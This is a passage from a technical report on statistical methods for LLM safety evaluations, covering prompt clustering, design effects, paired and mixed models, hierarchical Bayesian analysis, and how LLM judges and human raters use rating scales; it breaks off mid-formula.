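*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on a coding benchmark, which imply design effects of 6.3 to 9.6 for 10 runs. Harm grades may behave differently. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), stronger models varied less between replies to the same prompt, which raises the ICC. But the scenarios in a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions differed far less than the prompts in a general benchmark, which lowers it. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the ICC from their own data.

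Prompts with different wording can be dependent too, for instance when they paraphrase one request or use the same jailbreak template. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text) and account for the groups when they estimate robustness to attacks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when it resamples the data. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. With errors of that size, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis 24% to 43% of the time.

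### The same prompts for both systems

Most evaluations give every system the same prompts. A prompt that brings out harm in both systems then raises both means, and the difference between them is unaffected. Let r be the correlation, across prompts, between the two systems' expected grades. If both systems have the same variance and ICC, the design effect for the difference is

1 + (m − 1) × ICC − m × ICC × r.

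The next table again uses 10 samples per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, and gives the error rate of an ordinary t-test that ignores the prompts.

| Correlation between systems, r | Design effect | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

Two copies of one system have a correlation of exactly 1, so testing a system against its copy on shared prompts cannot expose this fault in an ordinary t-test. The t-test would look too conservative in that check, yet it could give many false positives when comparing two different systems with equal means. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind.

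The correct standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, only variation between replies counts as error. The design effect in the example is then 0.5 for any value of r, and the ordinary t-test is too cautious. For the wider population, differences in how the systems react to individual prompts also add error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

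Safety evaluators usually want conclusions that extend beyond the test prompts, because users will not send those exact prompts. But handwritten scenarios are not a random sample of what users will send, so even a correct standard error covers only the variation among scenarios of the kind the writers produced.

### Regraded outputs and shared raters

An evaluator can also run the judge several times on the same output. With q runs per output and a variance of ν² between runs, the mean grade has variance

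τ²/k + ω²/(km) + ν²/(kmq).

Rerunning the judge reduces only the last term. If the judge is nearly deterministic, that term is already close to zero, so reruns add almost no information about the system. Counting them as new observations, however, inflates the false positive rate. With one output per prompt and 10 identical grades per output, the design effect is 10, and a test on separate prompts gives 54% false positives.

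Some judges are less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models graded replies to 29 questions 50 times. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise in the judging made up 42% and 23% of the variance, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, averaging five runs would cut the variance of the mean by about 34%, while grading replies to five times as many prompts would cut it by 80%.

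*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reran GPT-4o mini 10 times on 200 items per task, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Individual grades could still be noisy, because independent noise largely averages out over 200 items.

Using several judge models can average out their quirks, but it adds no new behaviour. The natural unit for a statistical test in Petri 2.0 is therefore the seed rather than the individual score.

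Shared raters make grades dependent because some raters are stricter than others, and each rater's grades can form a very large cluster. Suppose five people each grade 100 outputs of system A, and five others each grade 100 outputs of system B. Even if strictness accounts for only 5% of the variance, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the t-test gives 42% false positives. If every rater graded both systems equally often, a rater's strictness would cancel in the difference between the systems, as long as it was the same for both. *LearnLM* (2024), which describes a version of Gemini for education, had each expert assess each system several times and used hierarchical regressions to account for the repetition.

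The choice of judge and judging prompt is another source of variation, and adding items does not reduce it. In simulations from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), confidence intervals that left out this variation therefore missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

### Averaging, pairing and clustering

The simplest remedy is to average the grades for each prompt and run the test on the averages. If the systems have separate prompts, this is a t-test on 50 averages per system. If they share prompts, the evaluator subtracts one system's average from the other's for each prompt and tests whether the 50 differences have a mean of zero. The large-sample argument then applies to prompts instead of outputs, if the prompts are independent.

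*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced many AI evaluators to these methods, which other sciences had long used. At the time, developers commonly reported benchmark scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller recommended pairing because it subtracts twice the covariance between the systems' scores from the variance of the difference. In the example with 50 prompts, if single grades have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.148 with separate prompts. With the same number of replies but shared prompts and a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.077.

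Miller's example gives a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half. The error also affects the often useful advice that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions. Under the same assumptions, the corrected minimum is about 730.

With testing by prompt, rarity also depends on the number of prompts affected rather than the number of severe outputs. Suppose system B produces severe outputs on only a few of the 50 prompts, equally often on each, system A produces none, and all other grades are 1. The test statistic is then roughly the square root of the number of prompts affected. Ten severe outputs on one prompt give a statistic of 1, the same as a single severe output. At least four prompts must be affected before the difference is significant.

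Clustered standard errors give the same protection in a regression with other covariates. For a single mean, the formula is

Var(Ȳ) = Σ_c (Σ_i e_ic)² / n²,

where e_ic is the residual of grade i in cluster c, and n is the number of grades. The ordinary formula squares each residual separately. Here the analyst first adds up the residuals in a cluster, so residuals with the same sign reinforce one another. The method needs many clusters, and a large number of grades from a few prompts is no substitute.

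Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without clustering. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the unclustered one. On MGSM, which asks each maths question in 10 languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an ICC of about 0.28. These clusters contain related questions rather than repeated answers to one question, but the calculation is the same.

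Extra replies per prompt soon add little precision. With an ICC of 0.5, going from one reply per prompt to 10 cuts the variance of a system's mean by 45%, and no number of replies can cut it by more than 50%. Using ten times as many prompts instead would cut it by 90%. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's replies, just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behaviour being tested, and it can increase the differences between prompts because a prompt that produced a mixture of outcomes may then produce the same outcome every time.

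### Linear and cumulative mixed models

A mixed model includes the prompts in the regression. Its linear form is

Y = β₀ + β₁x + u + vx + e,

where u is the prompt's effect on system A's grades and v is the amount by which its effect on system B differs. The model treats u and v as random draws and estimates their variances. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a linear mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates for two systems and extends them to any number of systems and to unbalanced data.

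Leaving out v can raise the false positive rate more than ignoring the prompts altogether. With 10 samples per prompt and both correlations at 0.5, the rate is 26% for the ordinary t-test and about 37% for a mixed model with u alone. The mixed model does worse because it removes the shared difficulty of each prompt from its error estimate but treats differences in how the systems respond to each prompt as independent noise between replies.

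The cumulative version adds the same two terms to the proportional odds model:

log odds(Y > r) = βx + u + vx − θᵣ.

The coefficient in a cumulative mixed model compares the systems on a given prompt and is larger than the effect in the pooled grades. In the running example, B lies 0.4 above A on a latent scale with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the latent variance came from shared prompts, the standard deviation for a given prompt would be 0.71. A cumulative mixed model that sets this standard deviation to 1 would estimate the same difference as 0.4/0.71 = 0.57.

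The ICC also depends on whether it is calculated for the underlying quantity or for the grades themselves. Langworthy, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating intracluster correlation for ordinal data*, simulated ordinal hearing-test results with a latent ICC of 0.8. The linear mixed model's estimates averaged 0.06 too low, while those of the cumulative models were within about 0.01. The cumulative model is therefore better for judging how consistent the underlying quantity is, but the design effect of a mean grade depends on the ICC of the grades.

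Bauer and Sterba (2011), in *Fitting Multilevel Models With Ordinal Outcomes*, were much more critical of linear mixed models, concluding that researchers can rarely trust them for ordinal outcomes. They simulated outcomes with two to seven categories in 25 to 200 clusters of 5 to 20 observations, with 500 data sets for each of 264 conditions. The linear model performed worse than the cumulative model in almost all conditions. Its coefficients were too small, and the bias fell to about 10% only with seven categories and a bell-shaped distribution.

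This does not contradict the good record of linear tests, because Bauer and Sterba studied estimates. All three of their simulated effects had a true value of 1, so a significant result was never a false positive, and their main results include no type I error rate for the linear model. They judged its coefficients after converting them to log odds, which the linear model does not estimate directly. Shrinking effects by 20% misrepresents a real effect but leaves a zero effect at zero. The simulated effects were also strong, equivalent to an odds ratio of 7.4 in a balanced comparison of two systems.

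Interactions are an exception, as they were for independent data. Bauer and Sterba note that when a covariate varies between clusters, a linear mixed model can produce spurious interactions and spurious differences between clusters in the covariate's effect. Conversation length would be such a covariate if some scenarios led to longer conversations. Bauer and Sterba's simulations avoided this problem, which favoured the linear model in this respect.

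They also compared maximum likelihood with a faster approximation, penalised quasi-likelihood, for fitting the cumulative mixed model. Maximum likelihood had less bias, and its intervals generally kept their stated coverage. But with 50 clusters or fewer, as in an evaluation with 50 prompts, its estimates varied more, and those from penalised quasi-likelihood were often closer to the true values overall.

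### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The UK AI Security Institute has developed mixed models for evaluations with several levels, such as replies within tasks and tasks within domains. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian framework that uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each task towards the average of similar tasks, most strongly where data are scarce. They argue that Miller's methods require large samples, normal data and equal variances. Only the objection about sample size is a serious one, since the large-sample argument does not need normal data and Welch's test allows unequal variances. It matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 results per group.

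In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The average over all items is about 78%, because most items are reasoning items. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains because it gives them equal weight, which a plain average of the two scores would also do.

Their rule declares two systems equivalent when one system's interval lies wholly inside the other's, which is risky in safety work. A system with very little data has a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one even when the data do not exclude a large difference. A sounder rule would first set the largest acceptable difference and then check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

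A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring the hierarchy can produce spurious differences between models. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning on an agent benchmark changed a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. The hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which is designed to stabilise estimates, so this stability is not in itself evidence that its estimates are more accurate.

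*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses hierarchical models to decide when an evaluation has enough data. Its tool fits a cumulative model to rubric scores from 0 to 10. In tests with 200 items and 10 repeats, it would have saved 57% to 92% of the planned trials on such rubrics and changed scores by an average of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for ordinal grades, it tracks the most common category and how concentrated the grades are. In most safety data, the most common category is the harmless one, and that can become clear long before the rate of severe outputs does. The tool samples more cautiously when scores are near zero, but the main tests never triggered this safeguard.

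### Judges that grade in batches

Some evaluators save money by giving a judge many outputs at once, but earlier outputs can then affect how the judge rates later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency. All three were also stricter in some batches than in others.

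Li and Ding describe these judgements with a mixed logistic model that has terms for the previous decisions, the first position and the batch. In theory, random ordering and plain averages are enough to find the best item if it is clearly better than the rest. Comparing two groups of items is harder. They simulated groups of 15 items with the same mean quality on the log-odds scale but very different spreads. A test on the plain averages gave 18.1% false positives with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The false positive rate of the standard test in the mixed model stayed between 3.8% and 5.5%.

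As in the earlier comparison of two systems with equal latent means, this bias comes from the unequal spreads, not from the order of the items. The more varied group does have the higher acceptance rate, so an evaluator who cares about that rate should use the plain average.

In a real application, the judges assessed 30 links between statistical terms, 15 found only by one method and 15 only by another. Human evaluation had favoured the first method. With Gemini as the judge, plain averages over 160 batches favoured the second (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²), while the mixed model found no significant difference (p = 0.24). The tiny p-value comes from rerunning the judge on the same 30 links. It shows that Gemini's acceptance rates differ reliably between these two sets of links, but 15 links per method provide little evidence about the methods in general.

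Li and Ding studied yes-or-no decisions and have not extended their theory to graded scores. Grading each output in a separate context avoids order and batch effects. If an evaluator uses batches, each should contain both systems' outputs in random order, and the analysis should treat the batch as a cluster. If each batch instead held 30 outputs from a single system, and shared strictness gave their grades a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.9 and an ordinary t-test would have a false positive rate of about 32%.

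## How human raters and LLM judges use a rating scale

An evaluator can account correctly for repeated prompts and shared raters and still draw a wrong conclusion if the grades do not relate to harm as the evaluator assumes. Five assumptions connect the category numbers to harm, and the table shows which models rely on each.

| Assumption | Linear model | Cumulative models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades go with more harm | Needed to interpret any result | Needed to interpret any result |
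| Steps between grades are of similar size | Needed to interpret the size of a difference | Not needed, because the model estimates the thresholds |
| The rater or judge uses every category | Not needed | Needed to estimate every threshold |
| Thresholds stay fixed | Needed to attribute a difference to the outputs | Part of the model |
| The grades describe one quality | Needed to interpret any result | Part of the model, which has a single latent scale |

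The large-sample argument uses none of the five assumptions, so a test of equal mean grades keeps its type I error rate when they fail. But a failure weakens the inference from grades to harm, and how much depends on which assumption fails.

### The graded response model

To examine a judge's thresholds, an evaluator needs a model that separates the judge from the outputs it grades. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969 for educational and psychological tests. In education, it describes how students of different ability score on test items of different difficulty. Choi and colleagues replaced the students with the graded outputs and the test items with differently worded versions of the judge's prompt.

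The model starts from an impression that the judge forms of output j under wording p:

Z = θⱼ + ε.

Here θⱼ is the output's latent quality, and ε is noise from a logistic distribution with scale 1/αₚ. Each wording has its own ordered thresholds βₚᵣ, and the grade is above r when Z exceeds βₚᵣ. The probability that the noise is large enough for this gives

log odds(Y > r) = αₚ(θⱼ − βₚᵣ).

This is a cumulative model like the earlier ones, except that every output has its own latent value and every wording has its own thresholds and α. Statisticians call α the discrimination, because it determines how sharply the grades separate better outputs from worse ones. In the running example, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. If an output has a latent value of 1.0 and α is 2, the judge gives the five grades with probabilities of 27%, 23%, 23%, 15% and 12%, so a single grade provides little information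 about the output. If α is 6, the probabilities are 5%, 45%, 45%, 4% and 0.2%, so the judge gives the second or third grade about 90% of the time.

Choi and colleagues graded each output under four wordings: the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Because an output has the same θⱼ under all four, the remaining differences between its grades can be attributed to the wording. They fixed the zero point and unit of the latent scale by assuming θ follows a standard normal distribution.

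### Whether higher grades go with more harm

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, describe a way to check the order of safety grades without assuming a model. Trained raters follow detailed guidelines and mark each output safe or unsafe, while crowd raters grade the same outputs on an ordinal scale. For each grade a crowd rater gave, the evaluator calculates the share of outputs with that grade that the trained raters marked unsafe. This share should rise with the grade. If it were 10% for grade 1, 30% for grade 2 and 25% for grade 3, that rater's 3s would not indicate more harm than the 2s.

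In the rating experiments by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, people agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and 15 rated each sentence for toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The LLM judges agreed closely with the average human rating, with an alpha of about 0.96 for sentiment and between 0.91 and 0.94 for toxicity, depending on how detailed the prompt was. These were easy cases, however, because a language model had written the sentences to cover a range of toxicity and sentiment.

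Judges do much worse on longer and more specialised texts. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations, built from six model families, with people experienced in the relevant occupation. These workers had rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 1 meant the response needed complete rework and 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits. The comparison used 4,501 of these ratings. For every pair of responses to the same task with different worker ratings, a judge scored 1 if it put them in the same order as the worker ratings did, 0 if it reversed the order and ½ if it rated them equally.

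All 33 configurations scored above the 0.5 expected by chance, but the median was 0.63 and the best was 0.66. A simple model whose only input was which words a response contained, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 0.64. Each response had a single worker rating, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the workers' ratings, and even a perfect judge would have scored well below 1.

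LLM judges therefore meet the order assumption on average, strongly for simple texts and weakly for difficult ones. Random errors in the order shrink real differences and reduce power, but they don't create false positives. If a fifth of a judge's grades had nothing to do with the outputs, the expected difference between two systems would be a fifth smaller. Consistent errors, such as grading blunt refusals as more harmful than polite compliance, change what the result means.

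### Step sizes and cutpoint spacing

The gaps between a cumulative model's estimated thresholds (called cutpoints in many software packages) can show that the steps between scores are unequal. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated quality scores on a 10-point rubric. The gaps were 0.82 and 0.86 at the low end of the scale, 1.82 and 1.60 in the upper middle, and 0.89 and 0.62 at the top. One point in the widest part of the scale therefore covered about three times as much of the latent scale as one point at the top, but a linear model would treat the two as equal.

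Dubois and colleagues say a wide gap can come from an important boundary in quality, categories missing from the rubric, or graders who avoid part of the scale. A narrow gap may mean that two categories are redundant. In their example, the evaluator considers adding categories where the gaps are wide.

The estimated spacing also depends on the assumed shape of the latent distribution, especially when each output has only one grade. In the running example, the shares of system A's outputs above the four cuts are 30.9%, 15.9%, 6.7% and 2.3%. These shares imply equal gaps of 0.5 if the distribution is normal, but gaps of 0.67, 0.86 and 1.08 if it is exponential, which has a longer upper tail. The last gap is then about 60% wider than the first. Repeated grades of the same outputs give better evidence of the spacing, because the graded response model can then compare each gap with the noise in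 the judge's own grading.

The best evidence on how far apart human raters place adjacent grades comes from the survey by Kaiser and Lepinteur, who found that the steps in life satisfaction ratings were only mildly unequal. Ratings of harm may differ, because the lowest grade on many rubrics means that the behaviour is absent, while the other grades describe degrees of it.

For LLM judges, Choi and colleagues measured the span of the whole scale rather than its individual steps. They took the difference in median latent quality between outputs with the highest grade and outputs with the lowest, and divided it by the same difference for human annotators. The ratio was above 1 for nearly every combination of judge and criterion. For the coherence of summaries, for example, it ranged from 0.98 to 1.66 across seven judges. They conclude that the judges need a larger difference in quality than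 people do to move from one end of the scale to the other. Noise in the human grades may account for part of this, because it pulls the estimated latent values towards the average and so narrows the human span. The ratio also can't be used to tell which steps are wider.

The assumption of equal steps is therefore unproven for judge scores, and the simulated example shows how an evaluator could test it. Unequal steps can distort the size of an estimate and make it harder to compare with other estimates. They can also produce a false interaction, as in the earlier example of a jailbreak tested on two systems with grades near the floor of the scale, but they do not affect the error rate of a simple test for a difference in mean grade.

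### Unused categories

Human raters sometimes use only the ends of a scale or give most outputs the same few grades. Researchers often treat a rater who gives every output the same grade as careless. When Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built a set of safety ratings called DICES, they removed 19 of 123 raters for low-quality work, including people who had given every conversation the same label.

Applying that rule to LLM judges would remove some of them too. In Lyu and Thompson's study, Llama-3.3-70B rated 97.9% of the responses 7 or higher. It gave different scores to the two responses in only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers had rated differently. Two versions of another model, fine-tuned to grade one response at a time, rated about 90% of responses 7 or higher. However, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a 2026 analysis of summary ratings, checked that both its human raters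 and its LLM raters used all five categories.

When a judge gives almost every output the same grade, a linear model has low power. Its tests are rarely significant, so they produce few false positives but miss real effects. A cumulative model has the further problem that it cannot estimate the threshold of a category that never occurs. Choi and colleagues point out that if one judge uses all five grades and another only 3, 4 and 5, the first has four thresholds and the second two, so comparing the thresholds directly makes little sense. They compare the estimated latent qualities instead.

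In safety data it is hard to tell whether a judge is ignoring the upper categories or the outputs are simply harmless. The same ambiguity affects the second statistic that Choi and colleagues report, marginal reliability:

reliability = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average estimation variance),

where θ̂ is the estimated latent quality of an output. They take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is not capable of judging. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects that the statistic also depends on how much the graded outputs vary. Suppose the estimation variance is 0.25. If the latent qualities have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.8. If the evaluator switches to outputs with half that standard deviation, it falls to 0.5, although the judge is just as precise as before.

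This may explain the lowest values that Choi and colleagues found, 0.34 to 0.53 for whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, if most of the replies were understandable. A good safety judge could look equally poor on a set of mostly harmless outputs. A better check is to include outputs of known severity from across the rubric and see whether the judge uses the full scale for them.

### Severity and disagreement among human raters

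Two people can put a set of outputs in the same order and still give them different grades, because one has higher thresholds. Psychometricians call this a difference in severity. A common way to estimate it is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries:

log[P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ꜀.

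θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension in question, and τ꜀ the threshold between grades c and c + 1. Unlike the cumulative models, it compares each grade only with the one next to it. It can separate a strict rater from one who happened to see poor outputs, provided that the raters' assignments overlap.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings of hate speech, where a more "severe" rater is less likely to label a comment hateful. In everyday language that rater is lenient, so the term is easy to misread on a harm scale. The model also assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every output. Mishra and colleagues consider such constant shifts too simple for safety, where people's experience affects which violations they perceive as serious. Their own data model gives each rater a separate function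 that links a violation's true severity to the severity the rater perceives.

Shifting all of a rater's thresholds can change the mean grade as much as a real difference between systems does. In the running example, lowering them by 0.4 has as large an effect as replacing system A with system B.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences between groups of people. One part of it has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All 104 raters who passed the quality check assessed every conversation, so no group saw easier conversations than another. The raters answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity.

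Which group of raters agreed with one another most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than the rest when agreement was measured by inter-rater reliability, but white raters did when it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

Most safety datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, which hides disagreement of this kind. If 40% of the population considers a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who was on the panel. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call these differences diversity rather than bias, because people with different experiences may have good reasons to set different thresholds for what is unsafe.

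Human raters do not share fixed thresholds. This does not raise the false positive rate when the same people grade both systems, each rater applies the same thresholds to both, and the analysis accounts for repeated grades from the same rater. However, the mean grade depends on the mix of raters the evaluator recruited. If a different mix grades each system, the mean grades can differ even if the systems do not.

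### Thresholds that move with the judge's set-up

An LLM judge's thresholds depend on the model, the numbering of the scale, the wording of the prompt and sometimes the other outputs in the same request.

LLM judges differ widely in how often they give high ratings. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, 61.1% of the workers' ratings were 7 or higher. For the judges, on the same responses, that share ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 33 judge configurations, 29 gave lower ratings than the workers on average, and Opus's average was 3.23 points lower. How well a judge ranked responses did not predict how far its ratings were from the workers'. A fine-tuned judge's average rating was 4.4 points higher than Opus's, yet both put about 60% of pairs in the workers' order.

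An LLM judge can match the workers' mean score closely and still misjudge the share of responses at or above a cut-off. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average error, 0.12 points, but it rated 78.4% of responses 7 or higher. Its scores were less spread out than the workers' and bunched near the cut-off, so a small shift moved many responses across it. This matters for figures such as Bloom's elicitation rate, which also counts outputs graded 7 or more.

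Calibration, which adjusts a judge's scores to match a sample of human grades, removed almost all of the average error. But the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings. Applying a threshold of 7 to them to estimate the share of acceptable responses gave a typical error of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating that share directly reduced the error to at most 0.1 points, but a constant fitted to the workers' ratings did about as well without the judge.

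A renumbered rubric can also change a judge's verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10 but left the descriptions unchanged, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. They then converted the grades back, for example by subtracting each from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict both ways. Because judges vary between runs even at temperature 0, they also repeated the original version and calculated

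deficit = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed runs.

The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and zero in the other. It exceeded 2 percentage points in 30 of them, and in 25 of those 30 its 95% interval was above zero. When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own grades 97.7% of the time but gave the same verdict on the reversed scale only 80.8% of the time, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same agreement across the two directions, 81.9%, but its deficit was only about 4 points because it repeated its own grades less often.

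The effect was usually smaller for criteria that the judge could check against a source text, such as whether a summary was factually consistent with an article. On a benchmark whose items are labelled by the ability they test, safety was the second most affected ability. Harm rubrics tend to be numbered in the opposite direction from quality rubrics, with high numbers for bad outputs. Kim and colleagues did not test harm rubrics separately, so it is still unclear which direction works better for a safety judge.

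Reversal can change the ranking of systems as well as individual grades. When GPT-4o-mini graded that same benchmark, the rank correlation between the two system rankings was only 0.29, so roughly a third of all pairs of systems switched order. However, five of the other six judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, and the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.67. Averaging the grades from the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually only slightly, and doubled the cost.

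The choice of scale matters less when the scale is conventional. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 judge designs for rating toxicity. Changing only the scale moved the average rating by 0.19 points on average, but by only 0.07 when they excluded the scale from −3 to 3. More detailed prompts also reduced that scale's effect. Each model tended to rate consistently too high or too low, so averaging three different models cut the average error by more than a third.

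Small changes in wording have uneven effects. Choi and colleagues measured, for each wording, how much latent quality varied among outputs with the same grade. They divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four wordings by its mean, and counted a result below 0.10 as consistent. Most results for text were below 0.30, while those for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. No judge was acceptable on every criterion. More detailed instructions usually helped. The published prompts for two of the text tasks contain contradictory ranges, such as 1 to 3 in the instructions and 1 to 5 in the answer format, which may have made the grades less stable.

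This measure can miss the change that matters most to an evaluator. Suppose a judge has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a typing error raises all of them by 0.4, so the mean grade falls from 3.0 to 2.6. Latent quality still varies about as much within each grade as before, so the measure is only about 0.01. Comparing the estimated thresholds or the mean grades would reveal the shift.

Thresholds can also depend on the other outputs in a request. Lyu and Thompson had one fine-tuned judge grade responses either singly or in sets of about five responses to the same task, with some examples in the prompt. The judge ordered individual responses better when it graded them in sets, but the correlation between its mean ratings of tasks and the workers' mean ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.10. It had come close to ranking the responses within each set, and ranks contain little information about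 whether the whole set is good. If each set came from a single system, a judge that did this would give every system much the same mean grade.

A shift in a judge's thresholds can still change the difference between two systems' mean grades when it applies equally to both. In the running example, if a lenient judge's thresholds were all 1.0 higher, the difference between systems A and B would shrink from 0.37 to 0.12 grade points, because most outputs of both systems would fall into the lowest grade. With 100 outputs from each system, the power of the t-test would drop from about 65% to about 35%.

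Judge scores therefore violate the assumption that thresholds stay fixed across set-ups. If the evaluator uses the same judge model, prompt and scale for every output, and grades each output separately, this mainly affects the size of the difference between systems and the meaning of absolute levels. If the set-up changes between systems, for example when an evaluator compares new grades with those in an older system card, the type I error rate can rise because two copies of the same system could receive significantly different grades.

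### Whether the grades describe one quality

A single harm grade often combines several qualities. In DICES, a conversation can be unsafe because it is hateful, is false or breaks a policy, and people may disagree about how these compare in severity. The cumulative models place all of these qualities on one latent scale. The linear model's test does not require such a scale, but the model's coefficient is hard to interpret without one.

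Grading each quality separately helps only if the rater judges each one on its own. Psychologists have long known of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or text influences the ratings of its individual features. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore had LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in the main runs, then repeated the runs with whole rubrics. They compared the judges with human ratings on nine sets of texts, seven of which used mainly ordinal criteria.

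On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, however they received the rubric. For a set of chatbot replies, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges may all be rating a different quality from the one people rated, but the same pattern could arise if the human labels are noisy or if the judges are all stricter or all more lenient than people.

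Strictness probably accounts for some of the difference between LLM judges and human raters, since on six of the seven sets every LLM judge graded lower on average than the human raters. Part of that gap comes from rounding, because the researchers rounded human averages up when they fell half-way between two levels. In a set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the labels were half-way averages, so rounding alone would make an unbiased judge seem about 0.23 levels too strict.

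The judges also made the same mistakes. The comparison included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that they measure the intended quality. Averaging judges worked well for Vaugrante and Hagendorff because some models rated too high and others too low, but it cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

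Choi and colleagues found stronger signs that LLM judges and people were grading different things when the items were edited images rather than summaries. The latent quality estimated from the judges' grades rose steadily with the human score for the coherence of summaries. For the visual quality of edited images, it levelled off or fell as the human score rose, and the correlation between human and judge ratings was close to zero. Rescaling the grades can correct for a judge that uses the scale differently from people, but not for one that grades something else.

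Evaluators therefore have to check, for each rubric, whether a safety judge's grades measure one quality. If they don't, the error rate for mean grades still holds, but the meaning of a significant difference changes. Odds ratios that change direction between cuts are a useful warning. If the low grades on a rubric mostly reflect tone and the high grades reflect usable instructions for harm, a blunt but careful system will have more 2s and fewer 5s than a polite but careless one. No single coefficient, linear or ordinal, describes that comparison well.

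## Judge errors that differ between the systems compared

Differential judge error is error whose average differs between the systems compared. A judge may penalise one system's blunt style, reward long replies or favour text from its own model family. Two equally harmful systems then receive different grades, and none of the tests described so far can distinguish this difference from a real one. A judge that grades every output a little too harshly affects the comparison less, because most of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one system's mean from the other's.

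### What the judge's grades alone cannot show

Suppose system B lies β higher than system A on the latent scale, and the judge raises all its thresholds by d when it grades B. A positive d means that the judge is more lenient with B. The cumulative model becomes

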